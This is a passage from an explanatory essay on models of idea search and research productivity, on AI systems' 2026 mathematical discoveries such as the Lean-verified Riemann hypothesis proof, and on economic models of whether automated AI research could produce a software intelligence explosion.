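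A bell curve also gives steady growth, with productivity growing at half the rate of the ingredients. But Jones shows that not every thin tail does. If the logarithm of a recipe's value follows a bell curve, the growth rate keeps rising. If the tail is thinner than a bell curve's, like the one demographers use for human lifespans, productivity rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero.

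The evidence from patents and publications favours Jones's model over Kortum's but doesn't settle the matter. In Kortum's model the number of record-breaking ideas stays constant, which fits the roughly 40,000 patents American inventors received in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model each record is only a small improvement, so steady growth needs more and more of them, which fits the later rise to 186,000 patents a year by 2019. Changes in patent law may account for some of that rise. But a count of breakthrough patents, identified by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones, also increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3 to 4 percent a year since 1970. Jones concedes that none of these measures is a good count of ideas.

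The choice of model also affects how much a leading searcher gains. With an exponential tail, the expected gap between the best idea and the next best stays the same size while both become more valuable, so the gap shrinks as a percentage. Jones points out that a firm that can charge only for its advantage over the next-best technique would then earn a shrinking markup. Under a power law, the best idea tends to stay ahead by a similar percentage, so its owner can profit more from the lead.

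In Jones's model, researchers who add a forty-first ingredient have to learn the value of another trillion recipes. According to Jones, the economist George Akerlof once said that most such combinations must be "like chicken ice cream". Jones thinks people can reject these ideas almost at once and spend their time on the few that look promising. He compares them to chess grandmasters, who often find the move that a computer chooses after searching billions of positions. Jones also assumes that each recipe's value is independent of the others, although recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar values. If they do, trying many similar recipes adds less than trying the same number of independent ones.

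### More draws or better-aimed draws

A grandmaster gains more from knowing which moves to consider than from considering more of them. AI could improve research in the same way. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) models how discovery and economic growth would change if AI became much better at predicting which combinations have the most potential. They see a need for such predictions throughout genomics, drug discovery, materials science and particle physics.

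Using a model to choose what to test can save a laboratory many tests. Suppose a trillion candidate materials have true values that follow a bell curve, and a model scores them all. Its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, where 0 would be useless and 1 perfect. The top score is about 7.1 standard deviations above average, so the material with that score should have a true value about half as far above average, or 3.6 standard deviations. The laboratory would test only that material, while finding one as good by testing at random would take about 3,000 tests. If the correlation were 0.9, the top-scoring material's true value would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, and finding one as good at random would take about seven billion tests.

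Choosing candidates more accurately can therefore replace a great deal of testing, which matters most where each test is slow or expensive. But the calculation assumes the scores are as reliable for extraordinary materials as for ordinary ones. A model trained on known materials may misjudge unfamiliar ones, and some of the materials it scores highest may be the ones it overrates most.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe research as a sequence of costly tests, which a model ranks so that the most promising come first. Their paper *Superhuman science* models innovation in several stages and finds that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for later testing, depending on the type of innovation. For instance, a laboratory that finds a good drug early may stop testing, while another may start testing drugs for a disease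 that had looked hopeless.

More machines will not produce proportionally more draws if they all have the same ideas. When Kirk-Giannini and Davidson published *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the singularity hypothesis, a reader objected online that running two copies of an AI system is unlike hiring two researchers, who bring different training and backgrounds. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI laboratory. Her copies would start with identical ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few Avas would be useful, but thought a company staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots.

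A million copies of an AI with the same blind spot might all miss the same idea, which is a serious concern when searching for overlooked ideas. Developers could vary the copies' training and instructions, though it is unclear how much variety this would produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an exponent of 0.75 to account for duplicated work, so a millionfold increase in researchers counts as an increase of about 32,000-fold. Under a power law with a = 2, the best idea found would then be about 180 times as good, compared with 1,000 times without duplication.

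### Falling productivity and a growing workforce

If each new record takes more draws than the last, the average researcher's output should fall over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for this decline in data on industries, products and firms. It measured research productivity as the growth rate that research produces, divided by the effective number of researchers.

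Computer chips are a clear example of falling research productivity. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law). Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year. They estimated that research productivity across the whole American economy halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

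Thorstad uses the chip figure, along with evidence from medicine and farming, to argue against the singularity hypothesis. Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same trouble, because good ideas running out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that they would have an advantage in absorbing large amounts of knowledge, since part of the difficulty for people is that they have more and more to learn before they can contribute anything new.

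Thorstad adds that even a mild decline in research productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement. If each doubling of machine intelligence took 20 percent more work than the one before, the thirty-first doubling would take about 237 times as much work as the first.

He also points to a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. An exponential tail would produce the same pattern, since the best draw rises with the logarithm of the number of draws. But a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Whether such gains count as slow progress depends on what the better player can do with them.

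The usual reply is that falling productivity per researcher does not slow progress if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Moore's law continued for decades while research productivity fell eighteenfold, because companies hired more people and spent more money. With AI, the research could also enlarge the workforce. Before the thirty-first doubling in the example, the machines would already be about a billion times as capable as at the start. If their research output had grown in proportion, they would do 237 times as much work in far less time than the first doubling took. The parameter r, the returns to research effort, is meant to measure whether the returns to AI research are that favourable.

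Thorstad's evidence makes a runaway process unlikely for a research workforce of fixed size, however large, and gives good reason to doubt that intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. But it does not show that a rapidly growing AI workforce would run out of useful discoveries. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the objections to the weak version are much less compelling.

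In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort doubles about every five months, compared with every 13 years in Bloom and colleagues' estimate. By their equation, technological growth would rise from 1.25 percent a year to about 65 percent within roughly five years, even as ideas kept getting harder to find. That figure assumes the workforce keeps growing at the same rate and physical experiments keep up with it.

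## What have AI systems discovered so far?

Most of the AI discoveries that outsiders had thoroughly checked by December 2026 are in mathematics. In some cases a model found an answer already in print, and in others it combined known ideas in a new way. It is harder to say whether AI has found anything people could not have reached, even in its most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

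### Answers already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on his website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was soon shown to be wrong. On Bloom's site, "open" only means that he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published research that he had missed.

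The model's search was still useful, because a keyword search can easily miss an old result if its author used different terms. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, saw literature searches like this one as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Good had considered this kind of information retrieval in 1962. GPT-5 did less than Swanson, because it drew no new conclusion from the papers it found.

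Within a year, models were producing important proofs of their own. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this was the first somewhat famous problem that a large language model had resolved. In August Anthropic announced a paper on the distribution of prime numbers, written by an unreleased version of its model Claude. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to provide one. The magazine added that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

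### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The model had been given roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results the company considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that for most problems the model received a single prompt, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open.

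That is about nine families of results per hundred problems. The figure is only a rough success rate, because a family may cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Many of the others came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

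Other mathematicians have since built on the formal proofs. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples, including two independent extensions of a result about multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and OpenAI's model proved that about n^2.25 are enough when n is very large. For n = 10,000, that would be a billion steps instead of a trillion if both methods had the same constant factors, but they do not. Nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster.

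The result that most surprised mathematicians concerned the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. For any number s greater than 1, the function is the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function's extension to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Each zero affects the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x. If a zero has real part β, the error can grow roughly like x^β. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that every zero has real part 1/2, except those at the negative even integers, which barely affect the error. If he was right, the error grows no faster than roughly √x.

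OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, a result weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and known as a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. For x = 10^16, this limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to the order of 10^14, ignoring smaller factors, compared with 10^8 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner with height, so they could not even rule out an error that grows like x^0.999. Roberts reports in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal. Kontorovich later wrote his own Lean proof for a zero-free region of the same kind.

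Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, recognised much of the argument. He told Hindustan Times that it used many things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". The proof was an overlooked idea in the sense used here if mathematicians lacked courage or foresight, but it was partly out of reach if they lacked mental capacity. A lack of courage plausibly explains part of why they hadn't found it. A mathematician could easily lose years on an approach that leads nowhere, which encourages the same caution that Rzhetsky and colleagues found in biomedicine. OpenAI could let its model fail on thousands of problems and lose only some computing time.

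### How the Riemann proof works

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page statement saying that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They also claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to related functions, such as those used to study primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a written proof.

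Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the statement. Its timeline starts on 6 October with a Stepanov-style determinant method that OpenAI had just announced, and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude therefore reached the full result 41 days after OpenAI's announcement, although they had already worked together for months.

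Sergei Stepanov, a Soviet mathematician, proved a similar statement in 1969 for equations over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution, meaning that each of these zeros counts many times. For instance, (x − 3)² has a zero at x = 3 that counts twice. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more zeros, counted this way, than its degree. If the degree is 1,000 and every solution counts as 50 zeros, the equation has at most 20 solutions.

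Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so Alpöge and Claude used high divisibility instead. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that a central idea in his account is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. Such a conflict can prove that a number is zero. For example, any nonzero multiple of 2^20 is at least 1,048,576 in size, so a multiple of 2^20 between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 must be zero.

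The proof uses theta lifts to get this divisibility. A theta lift takes an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, and produces another with a different kind of symmetry. Alpöge wrote that he had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding setting for whole numbers, which led to the plan of chaining theta lifts together. Claude then suggested using √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, with each lift imitating multiplicity. If X is a million, the chain has a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians, and he wrote that Claude had made tens of such contributions.

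Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* But Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Everything known about who contributed what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

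An online guide to the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest uses the theta lifts to show that certain sums over the primes stay small. For every small positive number ε, the sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout stretches of the number line that run from some Y to Y^(3/2), and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. A stretch that starts at ten thousand, for example, would end at a million. The second stage uses an integral called the Mellin transform to show that a zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound once ε is small enough. The third uses a symmetry that Riemann already knew. If there is a zero with real part β, there is another with real part 1 − β, so a zero to the left of 1/2 would require one to the right. The remaining zeros must therefore all have real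 part exactly 1/2.

### What the checkers certified

Lean relies on a small program called a kernel, which uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel can confirm that a file proves the theorem stated in it, but people still have to check that this theorem matches the famous one and that nobody has added an extra assumption.

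In this case, people had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched that version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

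On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. They had run several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint (2026) reports that the checkers worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. For the generalised hypothesis, according to the online guide, two kernels accepted the complete proof and all five of its main theorems matched reference statements.

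The proof's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. Volunteers trying to trim the original removed only about 8 percent of the code, and their version would not compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewrite of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while an ordinary computer can compile the new version in one or two hours. Rubinstein ran his own checks on the short version and found no errors. Newspapers also repeated Alpöge's mention of a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he said on 23 November that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

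Even the short version is very hard for a person to learn from. Rubinstein prepared an account of it with the help of several AI models, which by 22 November had reached 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Others have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also largely with AI, and no one has independently reviewed either in full. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the verification, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but not what the proof was. In early December, International Business Times still cited Maynard as saying that no human fully understood it.

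### Whether the proof contains new ideas

In March 2026 Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. If he was right, the proof's connection between prime numbers and chains of theta lifts might meet that requirement. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques.

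Much of the code seems to be existing mathematics. The volunteers found that the final argument needed only 6.6 percent of the original code. The rest built the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. But line counts cannot measure originality, since an original idea can be as short as Claude's one-line suggestion about the length of the chain.

In another footnote to his statement, Alpöge suggested a related argument that is short enough to judge now. It is a new proof of Weil II, a theorem Pierre Deligne published in 1980 that limits the size of certain numbers arising from equations over finite fields. Zhang (2026) wrote out the central case in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*. Mathematicians already had three proofs of the theorem, by Deligne, Gérard Laumon and Nicholas Katz.

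The new proof relies on an estimate that needs only undergraduate mathematics. Take a finite field with q elements and add up the quantity

t₁(x₁) × t₂(x₂) × … × tₙ(xₙ) × ψ(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙ₋₁xₙ)

over every choice of x₁ to xₙ. Each function t has size at most 1, and ψ is a standard function that turns an element of the field into a complex number of size 1. The sum has q^n terms, so its size is at most q^n. In fact most of the terms cancel, and its size is at most q^((n+1)/2).

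The reason is that the variables form a chain, each multiplied by the next. Summing over one variable amounts to a Fourier transform, which multiplies the overall size of a function, measured as the square root of its summed squares, by exactly √q. Multiplying by the next t cannot make it larger. The chain has n − 1 links, and the functions at its two ends add a factor of at most √q each, so the limit is

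q^((n−1)/2) × √q × √q = q^((n+1)/2).

If the variables formed separate pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + ⋯, the same reasoning would give a weaker limit, q^(3n/4). With q = 101 and ten variables, counting terms gives a limit of about 10^20, the pairs give about 10^15 and the chain gives about 10^11.

The proof needs the strongest of these because of a step known as the tensor power trick. Let α be a number whose size the theorem limits, and let w measure the size of the data that α comes from. Applying the estimate to n copies of the problem at once gives

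|α|^n ≤ q^(n(w+1)/2 + 3/2).

Taking the nth root of both sides gives |α| ≤ q^((w+1)/2 + 3/(2n)). This holds for arbitrarily large n, so |α| ≤ q^((w+1)/2), which is Deligne's theorem.

The proof uses known methods. All three earlier proofs use the tensor power trick, and with two variables the estimate is a version of a bound given as an exercise in an old number theory textbook by Ivan Vinogradov. The most recent tool that Zhang uses is a theorem of Deligne's that appeared in a 1993 paper by Katz, so specialists could have found this proof at any time in the last 33 years. Katz published a proof in 2001 but took a different route. By the definition used here, the idea was overlooked, even though some of the best mathematicians of their time had studied the area closely. However, it came out of Alpöge's work with Claude, and the footnote does not make clear which of them thought of it.

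The full Riemann proof might also have been within human reach. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. It takes a completely different approach and is about 940 pages long. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not ready to submit. If he or somebody else completes it, that will show that the Riemann hypothesis could have been proved without AI.

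Alpöge and Claude's own route, however, was within reach of mathematicians as a group but possibly not of any one of them. Alpöge wrote that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had expected to need. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to limited mastery of some of it, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. Different specialists already knew many of the parts, but perhaps no single person knew enough of them to see how they fit together. Combining knowledge from many specialties is the kind of advantage that MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI researchers to have.

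Experts also misjudged how near the proof was. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. These problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If people misjudged this problem so badly, other problems that supposedly need entirely new mathematics may also be solvable with existing tools.

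### Attempts that failed

Companies announce their successes but seldom list their failures, so the figure of 4,000 problems behind the October release is unusually informative. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge has not said how many other famous problems he and Claude tried, or how many approaches to this one they abandoned.

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems. The model solved two within a fixed budget, or about 3 percent, compared with roughly 9 percent in OpenAI's release. The two rates are not directly comparable because the problems and budgets differed and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Still, both suggest that a model fails on most of the open problems people give it.

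A success rate of 3 percent can be very useful if attempts are cheap to run and the successes are easy to pick out. A thousand problems would yield about thirty solutions, but if nobody could tell which were correct, experts would have to read a thousand plausible manuscripts, most of them wrong. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a colleague recounts that after the October release, one mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

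Many fields have no equivalent of Lean to check results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can complete the technical work without producing research that experts on the question would accept.

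### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Mathematicians can test a proof without patients, reagents or permits. Once the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it in hours, as often as anyone likes, and the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation. By contrast, Swanson's idea about fish oil needed a clinical trial, which still left room for doubt.

Easy checking also helps developers train their models. A model can attempt a problem many times, and a program can reward only the attempts that pass. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Both could be true, because much of what people want to know is hard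 to test.

Some algorithms are as easy to check as a proof. In 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the formulas. Testing an algorithm's practical value requires running it on real computers, and this one has not yet passed that test.

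Ideas in biology take longer to test. Also in 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin used published literature and the results of experiments that people ran on retinal cells. The drug helped the cells clear away debris, but only a trial in patients could show whether it protects sight. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen replied that it had already studied the system for four years.

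These finds look more like ideas that people overlooked than ideas that were out of reach. Ripasudil was already in use, and researchers had the cells and assays to test it. These finds also show that a plausible proposal in biology still needs a lot of work, whereas a mathematical proof needs little more work once it passes the checker.

### Who chooses the questions

AI could find answers faster and still leave many ideas unexplored. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations than those who did not, but the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by about 5 percent. One likely reason is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards well-established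 subjects.

The study covers people who use AI as a tool, and an AI that searches on its own may behave differently. A scientist who moves to a popular topic has to leave another one, but a company can run its model on both. The company has little reason to skip a neglected problem if it takes only a few hours of computing. OpenAI's October release spanned number theory, geometry, algebra, logic and theoretical computer science, far more than any one mathematician could cover.

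The October problems, Erdős's list and the Riemann hypothesis were all questions people had already asked. Some of the most valuable overlooked ideas of earlier centuries, such as the flying shuttle, answered questions hardly anyone was asking. The new proof of Deligne's theorem is closer to that kind of discovery, because mathematicians already had three proofs and didn't urgently need a fourth. Lean can't help people decide which questions are worth asking, because it only checks whether an answer is right.

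Human attention could narrow too. Within days of the Riemann proof's release, more than a hundred volunteers worked on shortening it, and others set about explaining it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a summer 2026 lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting existing proofs. If they take his advice while AI companies choose which problems AI works on, those companies will increasingly determine what mathematicians spend their time trying to understand.

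## Could AI speed up its own development enough to make discovery sudden?

The mathematical results of 2026 came from AI systems that developers had improved quickly but at a fairly steady pace. Discoveries would come far more suddenly if AI systems took over improving AI and each round of improvement took less time than the last.

Chan and colleagues focus on software, which includes algorithms, data, code and how a company runs its research. A company can use a better algorithm in its own research almost at once, but a better chip may take years to manufacture. The loop could therefore run on computers the company already has.

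AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about half a million tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by half a million gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, and a tenfold margin of error each way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, frontier developers employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research.

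### Returns to research effort

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ × A^(−β). Apart from a constant, this is the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse apply to technology as a whole. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra labour, and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one.

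If labour and software quality both grow at steady rates, the two effects have to cancel:

λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A).

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software improved by 12 percent a year while research labour grew by 10 percent, r would be 1.2. For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth at 1.25 percent for technology and 4 percent for research labour, which gives an r of only 0.31. A runaway loop in AI research is possible only if AI software is much easier to improve than most technology.

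Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

c × A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as software improves. If r equals 1, the exponent is zero and software keeps improving at the same percentage rate. If r is below 1, growth slows as software improves. With λ at 0.75, for example, a β of 0.5 makes each doubling of software quality take 84 percent as long as the one before, while a β of 1 makes it take 19 percent longer.

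A burst of progress is possible even if r is below 1, because automation could enlarge the workforce very quickly. Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 1, software quality has been doubling every 4.5 months, and automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 100. Progress at first runs about 32 times as fast. It then slows, but software still becomes a thousand times better in about four months, compared with nearly four years at the old pace. That would count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, even though the feedback is too weak to sustain it. But automation would probably arrive in stages, and the example assumes that researchers never run short of computing power.

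### How quickly progress might accelerate

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which compared past progress with past research effort in three fields of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90 percent credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

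The data behind these estimates are weak, as Ho and Whitfill emphasise. They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

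Averaging the central estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. They round up to nine doublings, which take

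4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At the end of that time, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The first three doublings take more than ten months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. All nine take a year and a half, compared with about 40 months at today's pace.

The calculation starts once AI systems do all AI research. It assumes that r stays constant, that computing power and data don't run short, and that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. That last assumption is reasonable if better software lets a company run more copies of the same system. If it makes each system cleverer instead, nobody knows how many ordinary researchers each one could replace. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, cleverer systems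 would add more research labour than the calculation assumes.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, despite any duplicated work. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 30 months instead of 17, so the speed of an explosion depends on λ as well as r.

### Computing power for experiments

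AI systems that do research need computing power both to come up with ideas and to test them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its present pace.

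How much a shortage of computing power would slow research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe two inputs with a formula in which, if labour L and computing power C count equally, the research they produce is

(½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If both start at 1 and labour then grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and output levels off at 2^(−1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2 the ceiling is 32, which matches the limit of about 30 times today's pace that Davidson gives in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The ceiling would be 4 for a ρ of −0.5 and about 1,000 for a ρ of −0.1. Even a thirtyfold speed-up would yield a great deal of progress before ideas became so hard to find that progress slowed again.

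Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson thought this was a persuasive argument against the simple formula, and concluded that ρ is probably closer to zero than −0.2. He thought the objection was weaker if researchers need experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs.

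Chan and colleagues report that, in work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI systems might learn to do this better. Whether they can is probably the most important open question about the loop, and AI companies have most of the relevant data.

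### Work that has to happen in sequence

The standard equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In the equation, a millionfold increase in labour speeds up progress by the same factor whether it starts from ten researchers or ten million. Philip Trammell argues in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) that this neglects limits on parallel work. If a project needs 100 experiments, each lasting a day and depending on the result of the last, a million researchers still need 100 days. They can run more projects at the same time, but they can finish this one sooner only by speeding up the experiments or guessing some of the results.

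Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that limits on parallel research add another parameter to the model, so historical growth rates are no longer enough to determine whether the feedback loop would explode. Those rates come from periods when research workforces grew by a few percent a year, so they provide little evidence about what happens when one grows a hundredfold in months.

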